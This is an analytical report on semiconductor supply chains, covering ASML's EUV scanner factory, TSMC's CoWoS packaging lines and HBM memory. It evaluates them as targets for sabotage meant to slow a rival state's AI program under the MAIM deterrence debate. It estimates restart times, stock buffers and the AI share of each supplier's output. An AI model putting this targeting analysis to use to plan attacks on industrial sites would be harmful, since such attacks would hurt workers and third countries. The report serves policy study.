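# Chip-making machines, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as targets for slowing a rival's AI program

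## How an AI accelerator is made, and why its suppliers are discussed as targets

An AI accelerator is a processor package built to train and run AI models. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best known. Companies that develop AI compete to buy accelerators in very large numbers because more computation has generally meant more capable models. Few firms can make the parts, and most of the critical work happens in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea.

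This concentration interests people who study how one state might slow another's AI program by force. They usually propose data centers as targets. They less often discuss three targets further up the supply chain: ASML, the Dutch company that builds the machines that print the finest chips; the packaging lines in Taiwan that join processors to memory; and the Korean plants that make that memory. Losing any of them would hurt AI, but it is much less clear how long the harm would last, or how much of it would fall on other industries and on countries outside the conflict.

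### From the scanner to the data center

Nvidia's B300 is an example of an AI accelerator designed by an American company and manufactured by others. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimates that the B300 made up 63% of the accelerators Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2025. Production starts in Taiwan at a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon discs called wafers. The fab belongs to TSMC, which has roughly 90% of the world's capacity for chips of this grade. Lithography machines there use light to project circuit patterns onto the wafer, one layer after another. The finest layers need EUV scanners, which use extreme ultraviolet light and are made only by ASML. Older DUV scanners print the coarser layers with deep ultraviolet light.

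The scanners already working in customers' fabs are called the installed base. Because scanners last for years, TSMC could keep printing wafers with the ones it has for some time if ASML delivered no more.

TSMC tests each finished wafer and cuts it into dies, the individual chips. One wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies. At this level of miniaturization, 50 to 85% of dies typically pass, and large dies fail more often than small ones.

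The accelerator's high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, comes from other suppliers: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. HBM consists of dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, stacked vertically to supply data to the processor quickly. Each generation of accelerator has needed more of it, from 80 gigabytes in Nvidia's H100 to 288 in the B300.

In Taiwan, TSMC places the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer, a method it calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between processor and memory, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), so a simpler method would not work for this kind of accelerator. Failures at this stage are expensive because TSMC has to discard the attached processor dies and memory along with the package.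 Packages that pass go to a server maker and then to a data center, often one run by an American cloud company.

A stoppage would affect accelerator sales sooner if it hit a later step in production. In Epoch AI's model, TSMC completes the wafer about ten weeks before Nvidia sells the accelerator. Testing and cutting take one to four weeks, and packaging, final assembly and final tests take about eight more. The HBM must be available when packaging begins. A halt in packaging would therefore cut deliveries of new accelerators within about two months, and a halt in wafer production would do so a little later. A halt in scanner deliveries might take much longer to affect accelerator sales, because it would first affect fabs that wanted to expand.

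Cost is a poor guide to which step matters most. Epoch AI finds that memory rose from 52 to 63% of spending on accelerator components between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025, while packaging fell from 19 to 15%. Packaging costs less than memory, but accelerators can't ship without it.

### Chips in place and chips still to come

An attack on a data center removes some of the accelerators already in use, but the owner can replace them if new ones keep arriving each month. An attack on a supplier reduces those monthly deliveries, though every installed accelerator keeps running.

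Losing access to new chips matters more when production is growing fast, as it has been. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest American designers of accelerators, spent $3.2 billion on components in the first quarter of 2024 and $17.4 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Nearly a quarter of their spending over those two years fell in the final three months. Dollars are an imperfect measure of computing power, but with growth this fast, a program cut off from new chips keeps the ones it has and soon falls behind a competitor that can still buy more.

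A developer with enough accelerators for its next training run could finish that run even if every supplier had closed. Losing a supplier therefore slows a rival's AI program only gradually, and has the most effect on plans that depend on future expansion.

An attack on a supplier also harms everyone who buys from it. In 2025 those buyers were mainly American chip designers. US export controls had largely closed the HBM market to Chinese buyers at the end of 2024, so a stoppage in Korea or Taiwan would have hit American programs directly and Chinese ones much less. A state considering such an attack would have to work out how much its own program, or its allies' programs, depended on the same plants.

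### Deterrence by sabotage, and its critics

Much of the current debate about sabotage goes back to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in 2025. They fear that a state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, could dominate all others, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. The paper argues that rivals would sabotage the project before it got that far, and that the expectation of sabotage should discourage any state from racing for supremacy. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a deliberate reference to the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

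According to Mazarr's summary of the plan in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the sabotage could range from covert operations that degrade training runs to physical damage to AI infrastructure. Besides deterrence, the plan calls for keeping advanced chips and similar capabilities from spreading and for staying competitive in AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang discuss Taiwan as part of competitiveness. They describe US dependence on the island as a weakness, because a Chinese invasion could cut off the country's supply of AI chips, and they recommend building chip factories in the United States.

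*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, treats the supply chain more openly as a target. It describes the supply of top-grade AI chips as fragile enough for a major power to cut it off "for months or years." It does not specify which supplier's loss would cause a delay of months and which a delay of years, although a two-month delay would be a very different threat from a three-year one.

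The critics mostly have data centers in mind. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research institute RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that the threat was credible and warned of a hair-trigger standoff. As Mazarr restates the argument, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and there is no obvious threshold for striking. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that large data centers are hard to hide or bury, that ambiguous thresholds can still deter, and that the danger of a panicked attack comes from the race to superintelligence whether or not anyone adopts MAIM.

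*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises other objections. It argues that outsiders cannot reliably monitor the proposed red lines, such as fully automated AI research, and that sabotage would probably only delay a determined state. Hendrycks and Khoja hold that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence altogether, because the threat of sabotage makes a race slower and costlier. They expect inspections and other verification to make the red lines clearer over time.

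In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney breaks the argument into three premises, with China as the saboteur. China must expect an American superintelligence to disempower it (Delaney's probability is about 70%), it must then act forcefully enough to delay the United States by at least six months (60%), and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the dynamic slows AI by six months or more. The review came after Hendrycks and Khoja's essay, but they had already answered an earlier doubt from Delaney and Peter Wildeford, who pointed out that the two countries are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja say automated research could turn a small lead into an enormous one.

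RAND's objection rests on the large number of targets inside a rival's territory, but the supplier plants are few and mostly outside both the United States and China. An attacker would therefore have fewer sites to cover, but would be striking a third country. Closing a supplier after automated AI research had begun would also come too late to stop it, because the research would run on chips the rival already owned. For a related reason, MIRI suggests earlier red lines, including one at advanced chip fabrication, where outsiders have more to observe and more time to respond.

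### Measuring a delay

Whether "months or years" is right depends on a handful of quantities, and they differ from one supplier to the next.

The time to restart runs from the stoppage to the first output that customers will accept. It includes qualification, in which a customer tests and approves a new line or part before volume supply. The time to ramp runs from then until output returns to its former level. Substitutes are other suppliers or designs that can replace part of the lost supply in the meantime.

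The buffer is stock that keeps output going after supply stops, measured in months of normal output. Nvidia's accounts for January 2026 list $8.8 billion of finished goods, valued at manufacturing cost. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $13.4 billion on components in the preceding quarter, or about $4.5 billion a month, so the stock equals roughly two months of output at most. About 700,000 of the accelerators in stock were older H200s, probably intended for Chinese customers. Without them, the stock equals about a month and a half of output.

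Buyers can stockpile if they expect to lose supply, but not if it stops suddenly. In December 2024, just before the American controls took effect, Samsung shipped an estimated seven million HBM stacks to Chinese customers, according to Epoch AI.

Suppose a sole supplier stops all production for six months, then returns to normal output at a steady pace over the next six. It loses nine months of normal output, six from the stoppage and three from the recovery. If its customers held two months of stock, they are short seven months of supply. When that supply goes into AI accelerators, the shortfall is the AI-specific delay, which excludes the effects on other industries.

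### How much of each industry serves AI

The remaining measure is the AI share, the part of an industry's output that goes into AI accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four big American designers took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and more than 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic (processor wafers of the 3-to-5-nanometer class). Epoch inferred these figures from company revenues, chip specifications and analysts' reports, because TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity and the designers do not report how many accelerators they make.

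The explorer that Epoch AI released in May 2026 gives a lower figure for CoWoS, 80–85%. Most of the difference seems to arise because the two figures cover different periods. In the quarterly data behind the explorer, the four designers took 98% of CoWoS supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then added capacity faster than they used it, and their share fell to 83, 86 and 84% in the next three quarters. The explorer's 80–85% describes the period after that expansion, while the average for all of 2025 is about 87%. The estimate of over 90% covers accelerators shipped in 2025, which were packaged about eight weeks earlier, so it includes part of late 2024, when supply was tight, and excludes the end of 2025, when there was more spare capacity.

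Epoch AI treats the other 15% or so as a residual that mixes AI designers outside the four, idle capacity and error, so it can't be read as packaging for phones or cars. The HBM share moved the other way over the same period, rising from about 66% in 2024 to 90% in 2025 and 97% in the last quarter of that year. The 2024 figure understates AI's share of HBM, because Chinese firms were also buying it then, some of it apparently for their own accelerators.

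People who call a supplier "AI-specific" can mean that the damage from its loss would stay within AI. They can also mean that AI buyers could not make good their losses by drawing supply away from other users. A high AI share points to both, but the claims are separate, and a partial loss shows why. If a fraction L of an industry's output disappears, AI's share was a, and AI buyers outbid everyone else for what remains, then the part of their former supply that they keep is

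min(1, (1 − L) / a).

If half the output of HBM were lost, AI buyers, who take 90% of it, would keep at most 56% of their previous supply, because there are hardly any other customers to outbid. If the same happened to advanced logic, where AI buyers take 12%, they could in principle keep all of their supply, and makers of phones, PCs and networking equipment would bear the whole loss. Epoch AI observed a mild version of this in 2024 and 2025, when accelerator designers found it easier to get more logic wafers by outbidding other customers than by waiting for new capacity.

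The calculation somewhat overstates how much capacity AI buyers could take from other customers. A design made for one TSMC process cannot simply move to another, contracts bind the fab to its other customers, and governments might well step in to protect those customers. AI's share is also rising as new accelerators such as Nvidia's Rubin move to the 3-nanometer process, which Apple already uses heavily. Even when AI accounts for a high share of a product's sales, it may account for a lower share of the output of the plant that makes it. Memory makers, for example, build HBM from DRAM, which nearly every computer needs. EUV scanners are even less specific to AI, because the same machines print processors for phones and data centers.

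## The factory that builds EUV scanners

ASML assembles its EUV scanners in Veldhoven, in the southern Netherlands. Losing this factory would affect chipmakers much later than losing a fab would. How much later depends on how quickly they are adding machines and whether they can still get parts and repairs for the ones they own.

### How an EUV scanner works

A lithography machine works somewhat like a slide projector that shrinks the picture. It shines light through a patterned plate called a mask, or reflects light off it, and focuses the smaller image onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. Other machines develop the image and etch it into the material underneath, and the fab repeats the cycle for every layer of the chip. Turning a blank wafer into finished chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months, according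 to the *Strategic report* in ASML's annual report for 2025.

The smallest feature a machine can print follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the width of the feature and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how well the optics gather and focus light, and k₁ is a factor that depends on the process. The best DUV scanners, called immersion scanners, use 193-nanometer light and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to about 1.35. A standard EUV scanner, now called low-NA, uses 13.5-nanometer light with an NA of 0.33. At the same k₁, it prints features about three and a half times smaller than an immersion scanner does. ASML's newest EUV model, called High-NA, has an NA of 0.55, which shrinks features by another factor of about 1.7.

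Light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers is hard to produce and steer. Inside the scanner, a powerful laser hits tens of thousands of tiny droplets of molten tin every second, turning each into a hot plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass both absorb this light, so the beam has to travel through a vacuum, and the scanner uses mirrors instead of the lenses found in a DUV scanner. Even very good mirrors absorb roughly a third of the light at each reflection, which is one reason the source has to be so strong.

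A fab without EUV can still print fine patterns through multiple patterning, which means splitting one layer across several masks and exposing the wafer several times. This takes more steps and more machine time, and each exposure has to line up almost perfectly with the last. An EUV scanner can often print the same layer in one exposure.

### Why only one company makes them

ASML competes with the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon in DUV, but neither sells an EUV scanner. ASML began working on EUV long before it introduced its low-NA platform in 2013 and shipped the first system for high-volume manufacturing in 2018. Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought stakes in the company in 2012, partly to help fund this work. High-NA then took almost ten more years. In 2025 ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development and employed more than 16,000 people in it. A newcomer would need to match much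 of this before selling its first machine.

It would also need suppliers. ASML says it buys about 80% of its materials from a network that includes some 900 companies supplying parts for its products. The German optics company Carl Zeiss SMT makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, also German, makes the laser that strikes the tin. These companies developed their parts with ASML over many years. Among its business risks, ASML lists its heavy dependence on a small number of factories and on a few critical suppliers of parts it can get from only one source. It also warns that engineers with the right expertise are scarce and usually can't come from other industries.

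The same dependence would slow recovery if the factory closed. Rebuilding the assembly hall would be of little use if the people who knew how to assemble and adjust the machines were gone, or if a sole supplier had cut its output in the meantime.

ASML can prepare for some shortages. In early 2024 it began planning for Chinese restrictions on rare earths, which go into the magnets in its systems. China announced broad controls in 2025 and then suspended them until November 10, 2026, and ASML reports no material effect on customers so far. But ASML had more than a year's warning, and the controls were in force only briefly.

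### From parts to a working scanner

Suppliers build the mirrors, lasers and other modules. ASML assembles and tests them, then takes the finished machine apart for transport. A low-NA scanner has around 100,000 parts, and moving one by air takes about three cargo planes. Engineers reassemble it in the customer's fab, then adjust and test it until the customer accepts it.

ASML has shortened this sequence for some customers with what it calls fast shipments. It does some of the final testing in the customer's fab, so the scanner arrives sooner, but formal acceptance comes later.

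The best public evidence on installation times comes from the first High-NA machines. ASML began shipping the first one to Intel in December 2023, and Intel announced in April 2024 that the machine was assembled and calibration had begun, so assembly alone took about four months. ASML shipped the first machine of the next High-NA model in early April 2025 and showed it meeting its full specification at a customer's site before the end of the year, so delivery, installation and adjustment together took at most nine months.

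Bringing a new type of scanner into mass production takes much longer. Intel has exposed more than a million wafers on High-NA machines but doesn't plan to use them in its 14A manufacturing process until 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Samsung plans to start using them that year, beginning with memory, and TSMC plans to start in 2030 or 2031. These customers have to develop a manufacturing process around the machine. A fab that adds another low-NA scanner of a model it already runs can skip most of this work, so nine months is probably near the upper end for an ordinary delivery.

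### Output, and the plan to expand it

ASML booked revenue for 48 EUV scanners in 2025, 44 low-NA and four High-NA. The number that left the factory can differ, because ASML books revenue from a fast shipment only after the customer accepts the machine. Some reports, including one in Tom's Hardware, give the 44 as shipments.

When it published its second-quarter results in July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 low-NA EUV machines. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was studying another 30% for 2028. If both increases went ahead, they would compound to 69% over two years. The company gave the same percentages for DUV immersion scanners, starting from about 130 in 2026. In *ASML Earnings*, a Morningstar analyst interprets the plan as capacity for 170 immersion scanners in 2027 and 220 in 2028.

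| Year | Low-NA EUV scanners | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 42 | Counted in sales |
| 2025 | 44 | Counted in sales |
| 2026 | about 65 | Capacity |
| 2027 | about 85 | Planned capacity |
| 2028 | about 110 | Capacity under study in July 2026 |

ASML sold 17 EUV scanners in the third quarter, according to results published in October 2026. That is an annual pace of 68, which fits the plan for this year. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that sales reached a record €11.7 billion and that customers keep raising their forecasts of how many machines they will need. The company now expects demand to exceed its planned output in both 2027 and 2028. It is looking for ways to go beyond the second 30% but has not announced a new target. Customers are already placing orders for 2028, and some have asked about 2030.

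Customers already want more EUV scanners than ASML can build, so it would have no easy way to catch up after a stoppage. If it lost six months of production, it could not make up the missing machines until it had expanded capacity beyond its current plans.

Suppliers may limit that growth more than floor space does. According to *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), the investment site StatementDog's machine-made summary of the July investor call, the planned expansion fits into existing buildings and needs no new clean room. To expand further, ASML would have to work out with suppliers what they could deliver.

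### What a stoppage would do to chip output

If the factory closed at the end of December and everything else carried on, TSMC, Samsung and the other chipmakers would still have all their scanners, and their output in January would be the same. Capacity would grow for a while as scanners already on their way to customers went into service.

The first effect would come from the scanner that should have arrived in January. Installing and adjusting it would have taken up to nine months, and the wafers it printed would have taken up to six more to become finished chips. The closure might therefore not affect chip output until as much as 15 months after it began, or sooner if the machine was of a familiar type. Output would then grow more slowly than chipmakers had planned, but it wouldn't fall.

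Because demand is high, that missing growth would be large. A stoppage lasting all of 2027 would mean about 85 fewer low-NA scanners, nearly as many as the 92 EUV scanners of both types that ASML recorded as sold in 2024 and 2025 combined. The number of machines understates the lost capacity, because newer ones work faster. The current low-NA model processes 220 wafers an hour at full specification, 37% more than the model before it, and its successor, due in early 2027, should reach 260.

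Chipmakers could soften the effect in two ways. ASML sells upgrades that make installed scanners faster, and these add capacity sooner than a new machine or fab would. Making 100 scanners 10% faster would add as much capacity as ten new machines of the same type, provided the rest of the fab could keep up. Chipmakers could also go back to multiple patterning with DUV scanners for some layers, at higher cost. But ASML supplies the upgrades and most DUV scanners, so both options depend on how much of the company is still operating.

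AI buyers get only about 12% of advanced logic wafers, so they could also double or triple their share of a fixed supply by outbidding other customers. A freeze in EUV capacity would therefore probably hurt other electronics well before it stopped the growth of AI processors. This makes the factory a poor target for an attacker who wants to confine the damage to AI.

### Spare parts and service

The effect is different if chipmakers also lose maintenance. Fabs want to run their scanners around the clock, and about 10,000 of ASML's more than 44,000 employees work in customer support, largely to keep the machines running. Service and upgrades for installed machines brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of ASML's total sales. That figure overstates the cost of upkeep because it includes upgrades that customers buy to raise output.

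Scanners can last for decades with this support. About 95% of the systems ASML sold over the past 30 years are still in use. Nearly all machines of the PAS 5500 line, which dates from the early 1990s, still work, and ASML has a program to keep them going until at least 2035. Its engineers have had to redesign electronic parts that nobody makes any more, recover old documentation and replace the knowledge of colleagues who retire. Because these machines lasted with such support, we can't infer from them how long an EUV scanner would last without it. EUV machines are also younger and much more complicated. Availability across the installed High-NA scanners is only now approaching 90%, even with ASML's engineers on hand.

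The timing would depend on which parts of the business had stopped. If only final assembly stopped, service could continue, and ASML might have more parts for repairs because none would go into new machines. If the supply of parts stopped too, fabs would draw on their own stocks and on repaired components. ASML reuses 90% of the parts returned by customers and its own factories, and it is moving more repairs closer to the fabs. Some customers do part of the maintenance themselves, and other companies also offer service.

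A fab would start losing output as soon as it ran out of a part it needed. If a tenth of its EUV scanners stood idle, and EUV was the step that limited its output, it would make about a tenth fewer wafers that month. A shortage of parts could therefore reduce chip output within months, while a halt in the supply of new machines might take a year to show an effect. There is no good public estimate of how many months of spare parts fabs hold, and this is one of the larger unknowns in any estimate of the delay. ASML can reportedly shut the scanners down remotely, which would stop them no matter how many spare parts the fabs held.

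### The fire in Berlin

A fire at an ASML component plant in Berlin in January 2022 was a small test of how quickly a loss of parts reaches customers. The plant makes components for both DUV and EUV scanners, including the clamps that hold wafers in place. The fire broke out during the night of January 2, damaged about 200 of the site's roughly 32,000 square meters, and injured no one.

On January 7, ASML announced that it had restarted production of DUV components and expected no effect on its DUV output for the year. It was still working on a recovery plan for the area that made wafer clamps for EUV scanners, part of which the fire had reached. New scanners and service for machines in the field both required the clamps, and ASML was trying to limit the effect on each. On January 19, it said that it could manage the consequences without significantly affecting the number of systems it produced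 in 2022. Neither announcement gave a date for the full recovery of the clamp area.

ASML's January forecast suggests that the fire had little effect on deliveries. Annual sales figures are less conclusive. The company counted 40 EUV scanners in its 2022 sales, down from 42 the year before, but it was also making more fast shipments, which pushed some revenue into the following year.

The fire shows that ASML can absorb the loss of a small part of one component plant when the rest of the plant is intact and all its engineers are available. Recovering from the loss of the main assembly factory or a sole supplier would be harder, because ASML would probably have to replace special equipment before it could restart, and it would have far less working capacity to fall back on. Multiplying the Berlin recovery time by the size of the damage would therefore give a falsely precise estimate.

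### Who uses the machines

Makers of logic chips (processors) accounted for about two-thirds of ASML's system sales in 2025, and memory makers for the rest. The memory makers' share had reached 46% by the third quarter of 2026, as they expanded to supply both AI and ordinary computers. These shares cover DUV as well as EUV machines. ASML also groups sales for making AI accelerators with sales for making phone and PC processors, so its figures can't show how much demand comes from AI.

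A fab can also switch a scanner from phone processors to AI processors within a month if both use a suitable process. Cars and household devices mostly contain simpler chips that need only DUV, but newer cars also use some advanced ones.

ASML's sales are concentrated in a few places. In the third quarter of 2026, Taiwan bought 32% of its equipment by value, South Korea 31%, China 23% and the United States 13%, according to Tom's Hardware. ASML's two largest customers made up 38% of total sales in 2025. If the factory closed, the loss of its EUV scanners would most hurt the companies that supply American AI developers, above all TSMC and the big memory makers.

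### China and the older machines

ASML has never delivered an EUV scanner to China. Under pressure from Washington, the Dutch government let an export license lapse in 2019 and has not allowed a delivery since. ASML now also needs licenses to export certain DUV immersion scanners, and in January 2025 the Netherlands extended the requirement to some measuring and inspection systems. In November 2025 the European Union put advanced lithography equipment, including DUV immersion scanners, on its own control list. This changed little for ASML, which already needed Dutch licenses for those scanners.

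American rules go further and cover maintenance. They limit the support that US citizens and residents may give to advanced fabs in China, even when the machines are not American. In 2025, the US government also extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, then suspended the rule until November 10, 2026 as part of a trade agreement with China.

Chinese companies still buy many of ASML's less advanced machines. China accounted for 36.1% of the company's sales in 2024 and 29.1% in 2025, and ASML expects about 20% in 2026. Most of this equipment goes to fabs that make simpler chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, could affect these sales in ways that are hard to predict.

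Without EUV, China's AI program depends on DUV scanners and multiple patterning. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, makes processors for Huawei's Ascend accelerators this way. The extra exposures take scanner time and add chances for error, so SMIC gets fewer good dies from the same equipment than it would with EUV. It therefore needs more DUV scanners, and more service for them, to reach a given output.

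This makes the ASML factory an awkward target for either side. A Chinese attack on EUV production would slow the expansion of the fabs that supply American developers without at first reducing China's own chip output. But if the attack also halted DUV production or service, China would lose a supplier that its fabs rely on, and Nikon is the main alternative for immersion scanners. An American attack on EUV production would make even less sense, because China doesn't receive EUV scanners. The United States and the Netherlands can already restrict new DUV scanners and service by law, and neither an attack nor legal restrictions would remove the DUV scanners Chinese fabs already have.

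China is trying to end this dependence. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype EUV scanner in early 2025. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor. It could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. According to Reuters's sources, the team had taken parts from older ASML machines bought on the second-hand market, and struggled most to obtain optics as precise as those from Zeiss. The government wanted the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

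The report relies on unnamed sources. Generating the light is also only one of the problems in building an EUV scanner. The machine must print accurately, hour after hour, and China would then need to build many more. ASML shipped its first demonstration machines in 2006 and needed another 12 years to deliver a system for high-volume manufacturing. The Chinese team has the advantage of knowing that the design works, and some of its members helped build the original. But it has to work without Zeiss and Trumpf, and even if it produces a working chip in 2028, China would still be some way from having enough machines to equip a large fab.

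## The CoWoS packaging lines in Taiwan

A halt in CoWoS packaging would reduce accelerator deliveries much sooner than a halt at ASML. But TSMC might also recover sooner than ASML would, because it has been adding packaging lines far faster than ASML adds scanners. However, TSMC added those lines while the surrounding fabs, suppliers and engineers were all working.

### From interposer to finished package

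CoWoS is named for its order of assembly. Chips go onto a wafer, and pieces of that wafer go onto a substrate. The wafer holds thin wiring layers called interposers. In the original version, TSMC makes them from silicon. It prints fine metal wiring on the surface and runs copper-filled holes through the silicon so that power and signals can reach the underside. This wiring is coarser than a modern processor's, so DUV scanners can print it and the packaging lines don't need EUV.

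A scanner exposes at most about 858 square millimeters at a time, an area called one reticle. The biggest interposers are several times larger. TSMC can join neighboring exposures, or it can use CoWoS-L, a newer version of CoWoS that replaces the large silicon sheet with small silicon bridges in a molded layer. The research firm DIGITIMES expects CoWoS-L to package 54.6% of the high-end cloud accelerators shipped in 2027, according to the Taiwanese news report *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* (聯合新聞網).

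Next, machines place tested processor dies and HBM stacks face down on the interposer wafer, where thousands of microscopic solder bumps connect them to it. Nvidia's Blackwell has two large processor dies and eight memory stacks in one package. TSMC fills the gaps with resin, thins the wafer from below until the copper shows, and adds a second set of larger bumps. It then cuts the wafer into modules and mounts each one on a substrate, a small rigid circuit board that spreads the connections far enough apart to attach to a server's main board. A metal lid carries heat away.

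Silicon, resin and substrate expand by different amounts as they warm, so a large package tends to warp, and warping can break its connections. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, called mechanical stress "a very tough challenge" in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Testing is also taking longer. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as the generation before it, and its successor, Rubin, could take up to seven times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Wei said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that test machines were in short supply.

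CoWoS capacity is measured in interposer wafers, not accelerators. A standard wafer, with an area of about 70,700 square millimeters, could by area alone hold 16 interposers of five reticles, a size TSMC already makes in volume, but only five of the 14-reticle size it eventually plans to make. Fewer fit in practice because rectangles don't fill a circle. As packages grow, TSMC will need more wafers to make the same number of accelerators, although each accelerator should do more.

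### Why ordinary packaging is no substitute

In an ordinary package, the dies sit directly on the substrate, whose wiring connects them. That works for a phone or PC processor with a modest number of connections to memory. A single HBM stack has 1,024 data connections, or 2,048 in the newest generation, HBM4. An accelerator with eight HBM4 stacks needs more than 16,000 data connections, plus power and control lines.

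Wires on an ordinary substrate are roughly ten micrometers wide, while those on a silicon interposer can be one micrometer or less. The solder bumps under dies on an interposer are about 40 micrometers apart, compared with about 130 on an ordinary package, so roughly ten times as many fit into the same area. Spreading the connections over a larger substrate would require longer wires, which are slower and use more energy.

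Designers can avoid the problem by not using HBM. Nvidia's LPU, a processor for running finished models, keeps its working data in memory on the processor die. But that memory is small, so a large model needs many chips. The processor in an accelerator already designed for HBM would have to be redesigned to use another kind of memory, which would take far too long to help during a stoppage.

### The growth of capacity since 2023

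Analysts put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) relays an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000 for 2026. Tom's Hardware cites just over 106,000 for 2026 and a target of 227,000 for 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* relays a *China Times* forecast of more than 130,000 in 2026 and 200,000 in 2027. Some of these figures may be averages for the year and others year-end levels.

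TSMC itself gives growth rates instead. In October 2024 it told investors that it was more than doubling capacity that year and would probably double it again in 2025. In May 2026 it forecast growth of more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, which would multiply capacity about 19 times. This is compatible with the analysts' numbers, which rise from 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 200,000 at the end of 2027, or 93% a year.

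TSMC plans to expand from about 130,000 wafers a month to 200,000 in 2027, adding nearly 6,000 wafers of monthly capacity each month. That pace gives a rough idea of how quickly it could rebuild. If TSMC lost a quarter of its lines, it could replace them at that pace in about six months, because tools for the expansion would already be arriving, but it would lose half a year of growth. If it lost every line, it would need nearly two years from the start-up of the first new line to regain its old capacity.

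A new fab takes longer than a packaging line. Wei estimates two to three years for construction and another one to two to reach full output. Packaging is also cheaper. TSMC set aside 10 to 20% of its 2026 capital budget, or about $6 billion to $13 billion, for packaging, testing, mask making and some smaller items, compared with 70 to 80% for advanced chip production.

### Converting a factory and building a new one

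In August 2024, TSMC agreed to buy a disused display factory in southern Taiwan from the panel maker Innolux for about NT$17 billion. A display factory already has large clean rooms, heavy-duty floors and supplies of power and water, so TSMC could install packaging tools without first putting up a building. Press reports put the first equipment deliveries in spring 2025 and forecast initial output around the end of that year. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* forecasts that the plant will exceed 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026. If these dates hold, TSMC will have gone from purchase to first output in about 16 months, and to high volume in a little over two years.

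TSMC's new site in Chiayi, also in the south, shows how long it takes to build a packaging plant on open land. Construction on former sugarcane fields started around May 2024, and archaeological finds interrupted it within weeks. At the time, officials expected volume production in 2028. Qin and Yang (2026) report in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* that by July 2026 the first plant was already in mass production and a second was preparing to open. So TSMC went from bare ground to mass production in at most 26 months.

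The existing building seems to have saved TSMC less than a year. Tools still had to arrive at both sites, and engineers had to install and adjust them. The comparison is imperfect because the Chiayi plants will do a good deal of another kind of packaging, in which TSMC stacks dies on top of one another. The second phase at Chiayi will add two more plants, and officials don't expect the site's infrastructure to be complete until 2031.

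In both cases, a company was expanding in peacetime while its other plants were running. They still suggest that TSMC could replace a destroyed packaging building in about two years, even without an empty factory to buy.

### Who else could do the work

Epoch AI describes TSMC as essentially controlling CoWoS capacity. Accelerators already use most of that capacity, so any substantial relief from a shortage would have to come from other packagers.

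ASE, the largest independent packaging company, owns SPIL, another large packager, and does most of its advanced packaging in Taiwan. Amkor is an American company whose main plants are in Asia. DIGITIMES expects ASE and SPIL to reach a combined 45,000 wafers a month of CoWoS-like capacity by the end of 2027, and Amkor to reach 20,000. The three companies' total would be about a third of TSMC's expected capacity.

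Much of it will go to server CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside accelerators. Packaging of AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera is moving partly to ASE and Amkor because TSMC's lines are full. These CPUs have several dies to connect but no HBM, so packaging them only partly prepares the two companies to package large accelerators.

Estimates of what these companies can do today differ widely. TrendForce relays an estimate that TSMC's partners add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. DIGITIMES forecasts demand of 466,000 wafers at ASE and Amkor for all of 2027, 5.5 times the 2026 total, which implies about 85,000 wafers in 2026, or 7,000 a month. The TrendForce figure may include lines that are still being set up, or companies that do only the final mounting on substrates, which TSMC has long passed on to partners. It would be risky to treat that figure as capacity that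 could take over the packaging of whole accelerators.

Intel offers a different method, called EMIB, which embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate where two dies meet instead of laying an interposer under all the dies. Intel has joined processors to HBM this way for years and has packaging plants in the United States and Malaysia. EMIB-T, a newer version for large accelerators, also carries power and signals vertically through the bridges.

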